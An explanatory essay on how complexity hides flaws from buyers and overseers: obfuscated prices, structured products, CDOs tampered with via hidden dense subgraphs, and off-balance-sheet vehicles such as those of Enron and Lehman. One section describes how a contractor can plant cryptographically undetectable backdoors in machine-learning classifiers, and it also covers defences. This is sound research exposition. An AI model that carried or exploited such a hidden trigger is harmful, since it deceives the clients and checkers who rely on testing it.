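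Buyers in the markets that became simpler avoided complicated products even when a simple one offered the same value at the same price. Fehr and Wu suggest that these buyers had noticed that products with more useless extras were usually worse deals. Products with more useful extras were usually better deals, so buyers had little reason to be wary of them. Complexity therefore lasted best when it came with something buyers wanted, and in that case a real seller would also have an innocent explanation for it.

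The sellers anticipated how little buyers would read. On average they believed buyers looked at 3.23 of the six products and at 3.26 of the extras on a product that had six. They tended to put the worst extras at the bottom of the list, where buyers were least likely to reach them. This placement looks deliberate, but Fehr and Wu count anything that makes searching harder as obfuscation, and they note that it can result from seeking profit, without any separate wish to mislead.

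In *Shrouding add-on information*, Normann and Wenzel (2019) found that sellers often hid the price of an add-on in laboratory markets with two sellers, but not in markets with four. This fits the model by Asriyan and colleagues, in which more competition makes products simpler. However, the six sellers in Fehr and Wu's experiment kept useful but confusing extras throughout, so the number of rivals can't be the only factor.

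Other evidence also suggests that many people dislike complicated prices. *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* (Edwards, 2018) cites a retail experiment in which shoppers were less likely to buy complicated promotions, which they associated with higher and less fair prices. In another study, people picked simple tariffs over complicated ones that would have saved them money. Some firms advertise to such customers. A few British supermarkets replaced multi-buy offers with plain prices, and the airline Ryanair has promised "low fares, made simple".

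Edwards calculates how much of this dislike it takes to keep two competing sellers' prices simple. Suppose 20 percent of buyers can't compare prices when both are simple, and 40 percent can't when one is complicated. A seller charging the highest possible price sells only to these confused buyers. If both prices are simple, it gets half of them, or 10 percent of the market. If it complicates its own price, the number of confused buyers doubles, but those who dislike complexity go to its rival and it gets half of the rest. The seller therefore gains nothing from complexity if at least half of the confused buyers dislike it enough to go to the rival.

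Educating consumers can backfire in this model. Lessons in comparing prices might cut the confused share from 20 to 10 percent when both sellers' prices are simple, but do nothing for the 40 percent whom a complicated price confuses. A seller with a simple price at the highest level would then keep only 5 percent of the market, so it would have more to gain from complexity. Three quarters of confused buyers would have to avoid complicated prices to deter it.

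An individual buyer who avoids complexity doesn't always save money. When sellers choose price and complexity together, the seller with the more complex offer charges more. But when they must choose complexity before price, as when they design a website, the simpler seller charges more because it can count on the buyers who dislike complexity.

### Structured products

Some financial products remain hard to understand even after the buyer has read every word, whereas hidden fees are fairly easy to understand once found. One example is the structured product, an investment whose payout follows a formula, usually linked to a share index. The French bank Crédit Agricole sold one called Fixeo in 2010. If the Euro Stoxx 50 index of large eurozone companies was at or above its starting level after 18 months, Fixeo ended and paid back 112 percent of the investment. Otherwise it ran for three years,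 then paid 124 percent if the index was at or above its starting level, or 100 percent if the index had fallen by no more than 40 percent. If the index had fallen further, the investor bore the whole loss.

Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied about 55,000 such products that banks sold to European households from 2002 to 2010, and kept 53,541 for their main analysis. A commercial data provider had described every payout formula in plain English in a consistent style. Célérier and Vallée wrote a program that measured complexity by the number of separate features in the formula, the number of scenarios (found by counting words such as "if" and "otherwise"), and the length of the description. Fixeo had three features, four scenarios and a 636-character description. A German product from 2002, which returned the investor's money plus half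 of any rise in the index, had one feature, one scenario and a 226-character description.

Complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period, with almost no pause during the financial crisis. More complex products advertised higher returns. Each additional feature added about 0.29 percentage points to the headline rate, which is the yearly return in the best case. This rate averaged 8.2 percent among products that had one, while the benchmark interest rate averaged 3.7 percent. More complex products were also more likely to expose investors to losing their entire investment.

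Célérier and Vallée calculated a fair value for 141 products linked to the Euro Stoxx 50 to find out what the banks earned. The banks' undisclosed margin averaged 0.76 percent a year, and each extra feature added 0.34 percentage points. The disclosed fees were not significantly related to complexity. A bank might reasonably charge more for a product that is harder to design, but it could have included that charge in the disclosed fee. The prices come only from July 2009 and October 2010, so the margins may not be typical of the whole period.

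Buyers of more complex products earned lower returns. Products with final results available earned 2 percent a year on average, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment over the same period. Each extra feature was associated with a yearly return 0.4 points lower in Célérier and Vallée's table of results, or 0.58 points lower in their text. The sample leaves out products that made payments along the way, and roughly half of the rest had no recorded result.

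The timing of the complexity is better evidence of intent than these poor returns. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, the gap between headline rates and market rates grew by 0.64 percentage points, and products became more complex and riskier. Banks don't set market rates. Lower rates probably make savers more eager for a better return, but they don't obviously increase banks' need to divide up risks among customers. The effect on complexity was stronger in countries where savers had been used to high rates before the euro.

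Célérier and Vallée conclude that banks used complexity to cater to people seeking high returns. They consider the alternative that banks were tailoring risks to customers' needs, but object that this would mean savings banks' low- to middle-income customers needed the most elaborate combinations of risk, since savings banks sold the most complex products. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because private banks, which serve wealthy clients, also sold products with more features than ordinary commercial banks did. On average, private banks' products had 0.20 more features and savings banks' had 0.24 more, although private banks' products didn't have significantly more scenarios.

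It is also unclear whether the banks wanted to confuse buyers or only to advertise a high headline rate. A bank can't promise 8 percent when safe investments pay under 4 without attaching conditions, which complicate the formula. Some buyers might have fully understood Fixeo's terms and accepted them. The undisclosed margin is harder to defend this way, because a buyer who could see it would have had good reason to go elsewhere.

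Professional investors seem to have had similar trouble with mortgage securities, which banks create by pooling loans and selling claims on their payments. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov studied US mortgage securities from the years before the 2008 crisis. Securities from more complex deals defaulted more often and earned lower returns, yet their initial yields were no higher. Risky loans may need more complicated deals, which would explain the defaults, but investors who understood the extra risk should have demanded higher yields. Buyers therefore seem to have missed some of the risk, but the yields don't show whether the issuers knew about it or designed the deals to hide it.

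### Did the same designs slow regulators?

All of this evidence is about buyers. None of these studies measured whether a confusing price or product delayed a regulator or led one to drop a case. The closest is Célérier and Vallée's account of how European rules applied to structured products.

Regulators could see these products. The European and US securities regulators used the same database as Célérier and Vallée, with its plain-English description of every formula. Several countries acted without first settling what the banks intended. In 2008 Norway banned sales to ordinary investors, in 2010 France limited products that put the investor's capital at risk to three features, and in 2011 Belgium asked banks to stop selling particularly complex products.

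Checking the banks' margins was harder than reading the formulas. Célérier and Vallée needed detailed market data and specialised pricing software, and they priced about one product in 380. An overseer who wanted to check the whole market would have needed a similar calculation for each formula. That work was at least feasible, whereas detecting certain rigged collateralised debt obligations (securities that pay out from a pool of debts) may be impossible in practice. Complexity also made work for the bank, which had to price each product to protect itself against losses.

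Most of the products did escape one important safeguard, a 2007 European Union directive's requirement that sellers test whether a complex investment was appropriate for the customer. They took the legal form of regulated investment funds, which the directive classed as "non-complex" whatever their formula. The exemption came from the legal category, so it would have applied even if officials had fully understood the formulas. Célérier and Vallée offer no evidence that banks chose the fund format to avoid the test. The later version of the directive treats structured products as complex.

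The 2007 directive also made sellers disclose their fees, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have given banks more reason to hide their margins inside the formula. If so, a rule meant to help buyers would have led banks to add complexity on purpose. Célérier and Vallée could not test this properly because the directive took effect at almost the same time across Europe, applied to many kinds of investment, and coincided with the financial crisis, which left no unaffected market for comparison.

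## Can a flaw be hidden so that no practical check would find it?

Banks' hidden margins on structured products are hard to check, but other flaws may be practically impossible for any checker to find, because some problems are far easier to create than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two numbers from the product takes much longer. If the product had 1,000 digits, no known method could recover them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

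In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) use this gap between the effort of producing something and the effort of checking it to construct a hypothetical security. It pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, is the last digit of a factor of a 1,000-digit number printed in the contract. Because the seller made the number by multiplying its factors together, only the seller can estimate the security's value. Arora and colleagues argue that a bank could hide bad loans in a similar way inside collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks sold in huge quantities before the 2008 crisis.

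### Why CDOs were supposed to protect buyers

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 and a fifth of used cars are worthless "lemons". Buyers who can't tell which cars are lemons will pay at most $800. An owner who knows their car is good will sell it only if it is worth at least $200 less to them than to the buyer. This $200 gap is the "lemon cost", and the higher it is, the fewer cars are sold.

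CDOs can reduce the lemon cost. In an example from the 2011 magazine version of the paper, a bank pools 100 mortgages that each pay either $1 million or nothing. A "senior tranche" collects the first $80 million, and the bank keeps the "junior tranche", which gets the rest and therefore takes the first losses. Suppose buyers expect 10 percent of the mortgages to default, but the bank knows that the true rate is 15 percent. The whole pool is worth $5 million less than buyers think, but the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that a seller with many assets can bring the lemon cost close to zero by putting them all in one CDO. However, a large bank sells many CDOs and decides which loans go into each.

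### Planting a dense patch

In the model by Arora and colleagues, a bank holds loans in *N* classes. One class might be mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in good classes default half the time, and those in bad classes always default. Only the bank knows which classes are bad. It builds *M* CDOs, each from *D* loans of different classes, and everyone can see which classes each CDO contains. In the simplest version, a "binary" CDO pays a fixed sum, or nothing if too many of its loans default.

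CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, illustrates this with 1,000 CDOs and 1,000 classes. Suppose 50 of the classes are bad, and each CDO holds 100 loans and fails if more than 65 default (these numbers are invented). A CDO with no bad loans has 50 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and fails about 0.1 percent of the time. If the bank spreads the bad loans at random, each CDO gets about five of them, and four or five of the 1,000 CDOs fail on average. If the bank packs 30 bad loans into each of 100 CDOs, those CDOs fail about 45 percent of the time, and about 47 of the 1,000 fail in total. With the same loans, the bank then pays out on about 40 fewer CDOs.

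The trick works because random variations in defaults nearly cancel out across many independent loans, so a modest number of loans that are sure to default can change the result. Arora and colleagues compare this to swinging a close election with a small bloc of voters.

The CDOs and classes can be drawn as two rows of dots, with a line joining each CDO to every class it contains. The lines are scattered evenly if the bank is honest, but tampering creates a dense patch, where a group of CDOs and a group of classes have too many lines between them. In the example, 10 percent of all possible lines exist, but 60 percent of those between the tampered CDOs and the bad classes do. A buyer who wants to detect the tampering has to detect this patch without knowing which classes are bad.

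A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 50 classes to see whether any group of CDOs contained too many of them. Such a concentration almost never arises by chance, so the search would reliably show whether the bank had planted one. But there are about 10^85 such sets, far too many for any real buyer to check.

Computer scientists call the general task the densest-subgraph problem. In the version that matters here, a checker sees a graph and must decide which of two recipes produced it:

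- **Honest:** each CDO picks *D* classes at random.
- **Tampered:** someone first picks 2*n* bad classes and *m* CDOs at random. Each of those *m* CDOs takes *d* of its classes from the bad ones and the rest at random. All other CDOs pick as before.

Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can do noticeably better than guessing if the patch is inconspicuous enough. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. The main condition for the patch to be inconspicuous enough is that (*md*²/*n*)² is much smaller than *MD*²/*N*.

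That condition matters because a buyer can take shortcuts. In the example, two ordinary CDOs share about 10 classes, while two tampered ones share about 23. Among nearly 500,000 pairs of CDOs, only about 20 would share 23 or more by chance, but tampering produces nearly 3,000 such pairs. A laptop could find these pairs in moments. At this size, the condition allows at most two or three tampered CDOs, hardly enough to be worth the trouble. Arora and colleagues write that most of their effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands", but their theorems describe how costs grow with size, and they do not test any particular portfolio size.

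### What the tampering costs

Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a portfolio *F* as the most that 2*n* bad classes could take off its expected payout:

Δ = E[*F* with no bad classes] − min E[*F* with 2*n* bad classes]

The minimum covers every way the seller could place the bad classes. The "cost of complexity" is then the extra lemon cost of a tampered portfolio that a buyer can't tell from an honest one. Selling the loans directly has a lemon cost of about *n*, where one unit is the full value of a class. With constants and smaller terms left out, the costs for CDOs are:

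| Product | Honest portfolio | Tampered portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CDO | *nN*/(*M*√*D*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) |
| CDO with tranches | *nN*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| Binary CDO built from binary CDOs | near 0 | *N*/4 |
| Tranched CDO built from tranched CDOs | near 0 | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |

In the first two rows, tampering multiplies the lemon cost by the square root of *MD*/*N*, where *MD*/*N* is the number of CDOs in which each class appears. If that number is 100, the lemon cost of ordinary tranched CDOs rises from about *n*/100 to *n*/10, which is ten times what it should be but still lower than if buyers bought the loans directly. The finding that CDOs can make the lemon problem worse than having no CDOs at all applies only to the binary kinds. Arora and colleagues reply that real tranches can behave like binary ones, since a loss may trigger a rating downgrade and a sudden fall in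 price.

Buyers who know about the danger can protect themselves by paying less, but this hurts honest sellers. Arora and colleagues give an example in which a bank needs cash and values each dollar of loans it keeps at 90 cents. Buyers know that up to 20 percent of classes may be bad, and the true figure is 10 percent. The bank can signal quality by keeping part of what it offers, but it loses 10 cents on each dollar it keeps. The losses below come from the paper, and the shares sold are calculated from its formula.

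| What the bank offers | Share it sells | Bank's loss, as a share of the loans' value if none were bad |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 31% | 6.2% |
| The senior tranche of one CDO | 100% | 1.0% |
| Many binary CDOs, to buyers who can rule out tampering | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many binary CDOs, to buyers who can't | 6% | 8.5% |

If the bank sold nothing, it would lose 9 percent, so in the last case the market has almost disappeared. Arora and colleagues chose the buyers' valuations in the last two rows for illustration, so the contrast between the losses matters more than their exact sizes.

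### Would this stop an overseer?

Nobody has shown that a bank hid a flaw this way. In the comments under the CITP post, Boaz Barak agreed that the paper had not thoroughly studied real derivatives, but expected real products to be harder to check. Real banks also don't assemble CDOs at random. The magazine version mentions that in 2010 the US securities regulator accused Goldman Sachs of working with an investor to choose particularly bad mortgages for a CDO called Abacus, which the investor was betting against. But the buyers didn't know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and withholding that information doesn't require an intractable puzzle.

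An overseer also has powers that the buyer in the model lacks. The known detection methods need the seller's entire set of products, which Arora and colleagues think only law enforcement might obtain. The scheme also depends on secrecy as well as complexity, because an overseer could demand the bank's own records of which classes it considered bad and then check for tampering by counting the bad classes in each CDO.

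Detection after the fact is easier too. In the basic model every loan in a bad class defaults, so a buyer can identify the bad classes from the defaults. In slides for a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues nevertheless state that a buyer seems to have no way to prove in court that the seller cheated. The 2012 paper is more careful. It changes the model so that default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones, so many good classes look bad. Finding the patch then seems hard even when all the results are known, but the proof needs a further assumption and a slightly different kind of random graph. Even then, a buyer might be able to tell that something was wrong without being able to locate it.

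An honest seller has no known simple way to prove that an arbitrary portfolio contains no dense patch, so shifting the burden of proof to sellers does not easily solve the problem. Arora and colleagues also consider a contract that fines the seller if anyone finds a dense patch. But a patch might arise without the seller's knowledge, so a buyer who found one could collect the fine from an honest firm.

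A better approach is to change the product. An earlier draft by Arora and colleagues (2009) suggests replacing the count of defaults with a "tree of majorities", which takes the majority result in each group of three loans, then the majority in each group of three results, and so on. A seller then needs so many more bad loans to sway the outcome that a buyer can detect the tampering once the results are known. But even an honest version pays out only half the time, so it cannot replace a safe senior tranche. The slides call the idea "very preliminary".

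Zuckerman (2010) proposes a more practical solution in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*. Mathematicians can construct particular graphs that provably have no dense patches, even though searching an arbitrary graph for them may be infeasible. A seller required to use one of these graphs gains very little, however it assigns its loans to positions. The buyer only has to confirm that the seller used the right graph. The proof covers tranches of any size and loans whose defaults are related through common factors such as the state of the economy. It requires each asset to appear in fairly few CDOs, and it doesn't cover CDOs built from other CDOs. Zuckerman suggests that a regulator might mandate such graphs, or that sellers might adopt them to attract buyers.

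### Backdoors in machine-learning models

The CDO proof concerns a seller who hides bad assets. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a seller can also hide a way to control a product after delivering it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, here a model that decides whether to approve loans. The company plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor, because applications altered in this way almost never occur naturally.

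Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing inputs that carry valid signatures doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones. However, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise the added component, so an inspector who reads the model's code might notice it.

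The second method also survives full inspection, but they proved it only for certain simple networks. One such network has a single hidden layer and computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

The procedure draws the numbers *gᵢ* at random and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The company follows it exactly, on the data the bank specified, but draws the *gᵢ* from a rigged source. Adding a small secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of each term and reverses the decision. Telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are infeasible, no efficient checker can tell whether the backdoor exists, even with all the weights and training data. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract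 one from the other to get the secret vector, a weakness the signature version lacks.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this second method a proof of concept. Companies usually go on to train all of a network's weights, and the proof doesn't show that the backdoor would survive this training. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor do survive it.

The proposed defences don't rely on finding the backdoor. A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, but this works only if the client knows which training procedure it wants. As with Zuckerman's graphs, this approach constrains how the seller builds the product instead of searching the finished product for flaws. Another defence averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels out small changes. It fails if the backdoor uses larger changes than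 the client expected. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), a later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved any of these hardness assumptions. *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026) reports that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open on December 3, 2026. If the two turned out to be equal, the assumptions behind the proofs about both CDOs and backdoors would be false. A proof that they differ would not be enough to establish those assumptions, because it would show only that some cases are hard, and hiding a flaw requires typical cases to be hard. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary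 published with the magazine version, warns that the assumption behind the CDO result is less standard than P ≠ NP and might be false.

Recent work has strengthened the evidence that dense patches in a graph are hard to find. The best-studied case is the hidden clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another. According to *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025), exhaustive search can detect a clique with more than about 2 log₂ *n* points in a graph of *n* points, but all known polynomial-time tests fail when the clique is much smaller than √*n*. For a million points, these limits are about 40 and 1,000.

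*Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) conjectures that such gaps are inherent, and shows that a broad family of tests based on low-degree polynomials fails inside them. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) reports that the success or failure of these tests has correctly predicted where many problems become hard, including planted cliques and dense subgraphs. This evidence covers only a restricted class of methods, and a new kind of algorithm could still succeed where these tests fail. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that the classical theory of typical-case difficulty doesn't help with such problems.

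In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its AI models, that would let a quantum computer solve certain problems on lattices with special structure much faster than before. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) found that the attack does not break the US encryption and signature standards based on lattices, but expected the attack to improve. The backdoor proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on general lattices, so this attack doesn't refute it. Their signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which could exist even if every lattice problem turned out to be easy to solve.

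## How do off-balance-sheet vehicles keep debt out of sight?

A company can hide debt by using a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to hold particular assets and debts. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets and $5 billion in debt wants a $2 billion plant. If it borrows the money itself, its debt rises from $5 billion to $7 billion, or from 50 to 58 percent of its assets. Alternatively, outside investors can put $100 million into a new vehicle, which borrows the other $1.9 billion, builds the plant and rents it to the company. The company then still reports $5 billion in debt. Its obligations to the vehicle are off-balance-sheet, which means accounting rules don't require it to record them as its own debt.

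The company may still carry most of the risk. Few lenders will trust a vehicle with so little capital unless the company supports it, for example with a guarantee. If the guarantee covers the whole loan, the company is liable for the same amount as if it had borrowed directly.

Vehicles also have ordinary uses. They can keep the plant out of reach of the company's other creditors, and securitisation, the process behind mortgage securities and CDOs, needs an entity to hold the loans. Accounting rules therefore allow vehicles but set out when a company must "consolidate" one, which means adding its assets and debts to the company's own. Under current US rules, a company must consolidate a thinly capitalised vehicle if it has both of the following:

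- power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance
- a share in the vehicle's losses or gains that could be significant

This test is the product of two earlier failures.

### Enron's partnerships

When Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, a company could leave a vehicle off its books if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and had put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. The investor's equity had to stay at risk, but the other 97 percent could be debt, even debt that Enron guaranteed.

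A committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, reported in February 2002 that Enron had missed even this low target. In 1997 a California pension fund was leaving JEDI, its joint venture with Enron. If Enron had bought the fund's half, it would have had to put JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet. Instead, a vehicle called Chewco, managed by an Enron employee, bought the stake for $383 million. Chewco borrowed $240 million from Barclays with Enron's guarantee and received $132 million from JEDI. That left about $11 million, or 3 percent, to come from outside. Barclays lent most of this too, but it demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI provided. More than half of the supposedly independent money was therefore never at risk. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added $711 million to its debt for 1997 and took $405 million off its profits for 1997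 to 2000.

One of the partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, supplied the outside equity for four vehicles called the Raptors, which were supposed to insure Enron's investments against losses. But the Raptors relied largely on Enron's own shares to pay claims, so they could not cover the losses if the shares and the investments fell together. Fastow's partnership got back $41 million on the $30 million it put into one Raptor before that Raptor had insured anything. The Powers report found that the Raptors inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. It concluded that Enron had apparently designed many of its most significant transactions to improve its accounts, "not to achieve bona fide economic objectives or to transfer risk".

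Neal Batson, the court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, looked at a wider range of transactions. He found that six accounting techniques had produced 96 percent of the company's reported profit for 2000 and had let it report $10.2 billion in debt when it actually owed $22.1 billion.

One of the six, the "prepay", made loans look like trades in gas or oil. Mahonia, a Jersey vehicle that worked with the bank Chase, paid Enron in advance for gas that Enron would deliver later. Other contracts among the three cancelled out the effect of any change in the gas price, so Enron got cash immediately and owed a larger fixed sum later, which is a loan. In a 1998 email that Senate investigators published, a Chase banker wrote that Enron loved these deals because they were "able to hide funded debt from their equity analysts".

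That email identifies the audience as share analysts. Batson likewise traced the techniques to Enron's need for cash and for an investment-grade credit rating, which its trading business depended on. The US securities regulator, the SEC, was hardly an obstacle, as its staff had not reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997, according to Senate investigators.

Enron's tax shelters are better evidence of complexity hindering an overseer. In 2003, the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation concluded that Enron "excelled at making complexity an ally" and wrote that anyone reviewing these transactions could not easily have understood their terms or purpose.

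Enron mentioned its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in footnotes. The Powers report called these disclosures "obtuse" and found that they left out Fastow's earnings from the partnerships, which turned out to be at least $30 million. An Enron lawyer had told Fastow that the decision not to disclose the figure was "a close call".

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC made companies describe off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section of their reports. In 2003 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the 3 percent rule for most vehicles. A company now had to consolidate a vehicle if it would bear most of the vehicle's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains.

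### Bank conduits before 2008

Banks had their own vehicles, called conduits, which held long-term loans and securities. A conduit paid for these by selling commercial paper, which is debt that falls due within weeks or months, so it constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), the economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits while continuing to guarantee them.

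Most of the guarantees were "liquidity" guarantees, in which the bank promised to provide the cash if the conduit couldn't sell new paper, unless the conduit's assets were already in default. The paper fell due so quickly that investors could nearly always get out before the assets formally defaulted, so guarantees that in theory covered only a shortage of cash largely protected investors against bad loans too.

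Banks needed much less capital to provide a liquidity guarantee on loans than to hold the loans themselves. Capital is the money from shareholders that a bank must have available to absorb losses. A bank that kept $1 billion of ordinary loans on its own books needed about $80 million of capital. Under a US rule from 2004, it needed only about $8 million for a liquidity guarantee on the same loans, and before that it had generally needed none.

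Investors largely stopped buying this paper in August 2007. The banks honoured their guarantees and bore the losses, while outside investors lost very little. The conduits had reduced the banks' capital requirements without transferring much of the risk to investors.

Acharya and colleagues have unusually good evidence that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements, because they could compare banks under different incentives. Banks with less capital made more use of the guarantees that required little capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether assets were on or off the balance sheet, and banks there did not sponsor conduits. In the United States, conduits stopped growing after Enron's collapse, while it was unclear whether banks would have to hold more capital against them. Growth resumed after regulators exempted conduits from the effect of the new accounting rule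 in 2004.

Regulators had set the low charge for liquidity guarantees themselves and had chosen to grant the exemption, so the banks did not need to confuse them to keep debt out of sight. But the regulators underestimated what the guarantees could cost. Some senior bankers understood the guarantees no better. Citigroup had promised to buy $25 billion of commercial paper backed by CDOs if investors no longer wanted it. Robert Rubin, who chaired the bank's executive committee, said afterwards that he first learned of these promises in the summer of 2007.

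In 2009 the FASB replaced the calculation of expected losses with the current test, which is based on power over the vehicle and a significant stake in it. It also abolished an exemption for certain securitisation vehicles. Bank regulators ended the conduits' special treatment in the capital rules soon afterwards. At the start of 2010 Citigroup had to bring another $137 billion of assets onto its balance sheet.

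### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers moved debt out of sight without a special vehicle. Like other banks, it borrowed through repurchase agreements, or "repos". In a repo, the borrower hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan, so the bonds stay on the borrower's balance sheet and the obligation to repay the cash appears as a debt.

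In Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105 percent of the cash it received. Under accounting rules, whether this counted as a sale depended on whether Lehman had given up control of the bonds, which depended partly on whether it held enough cash to buy them back. Lehman argued that it had given up control because it received less cash than the bonds were worth, and it recorded a sale. It then used the cash to repay other debts just before the end of the quarter, when it had to report its balance sheet. A few days later, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

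Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, published the amounts in March 2010. Leverage here means Lehman's net assets divided by its capital.

| Quarter | Removed through Repo 105 | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter of 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter of 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

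Lehman's internal records leave little doubt that it used Repo 105 to shrink its balance sheet. Its global financial controller told the examiner that this was the only purpose and that there was "no substance to the transactions". A senior executive called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email. No US law firm would give an opinion that the transactions were true sales, so Lehman relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and ran them through its European arm. The transactions also cost more than ordinary repos and peaked at the end of each quarter, which would make no sense if Lehman had only needed cash.

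Valukas found that investors, credit rating agencies, regulators and even Lehman's own board did not know about the practice. Lehman's public accounts described its repos as loans. Investors and rating agencies were probably the main targets, because they were watching Lehman's leverage closely in 2008, but regulators were deceived too. Complexity played only a small part, because one sentence in Lehman's filings would have exposed the scheme, and Lehman left it out. In 2011 the FASB dropped the test of whether the borrower held enough cash to buy the bonds back, which closed the route Lehman had used.

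### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Vehicles have returned on a large scale to finance data centres for AI. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to build the Hyperion campus in Louisiana at a cost of about $27 billion. Its partner was a group of funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The deal has five main steps:

1. Meta put land and unfinished buildings into the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.
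2. Blue Owl's funds took 80 percent of the venture and Meta kept 20 percent. Each side must pay its share of the construction costs, or roughly $21.6 billion and $5.4 billion.
3. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds privately to the investment manager PIMCO and others. BlackRock, another investment manager, bought more than $3 billion of them, Fortune (2025) reported.
4. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it is built. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it.
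5. Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, it may have to make up the difference.

Meta confirmed this structure in its report for the first quarter of 2026. According to the report, the leases will start in 2029, and Meta can extend them to a total of 20 years. The guarantee's threshold is about $28 billion and declines over time. Suppose that Meta left when the threshold was $24 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion (both invented figures). If certain other conditions were met, Meta would owe the venture the $9 billion difference. If the campus was worth $24 billion or more, Meta would owe nothing.

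Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion, 1.7 times the estimated cost of the campus. The funding figure below is that total minus the other three figures.

| Part of Meta's exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment in the venture so far | $2.37 billion |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion |
| Guarantee, at its highest | about $28 billion |
| Further funding that Meta has promised | about $3.3 billion |

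Only the first item was on Meta's balance sheet at the end of March 2026, as an asset. A loss near the maximum is very unlikely, since the campus would have to become worthless while the guarantee was at its highest. But the balance sheet shows none of the other $43.6 billion, so it gives a poor idea of how much Meta could lose on the project.

Three accounting judgments keep those obligations off Meta's balance sheet. US companies have had to record most leases as liabilities since 2019, but only once the lease begins. Meta has recorded nothing for the guarantee because it doesn't consider a payment probable. It also doesn't consolidate the venture, so the venture's debt stays out of Meta's accounts.

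That last judgment depends on the test of power and significant stakes. Meta's exposure is plainly significant, so what remains is to decide who has the power. Meta argues that the venture's performance depends most on decisions about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and that it doesn't control those decisions. This argument has some logic, because Meta can leave after four years, and the venture's owners would then depend on finding someone else to use an enormous data centre.

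But remarketing matters only if Meta leaves. Until then, Meta manages the construction and the property, and is the only tenant. It also decides whether to renew, which probably affects the venture's financial results more than anything the other owners can do. Someone who expects Meta to stay for 20 years would see Hyperion as a Meta data centre that other people have paid for.

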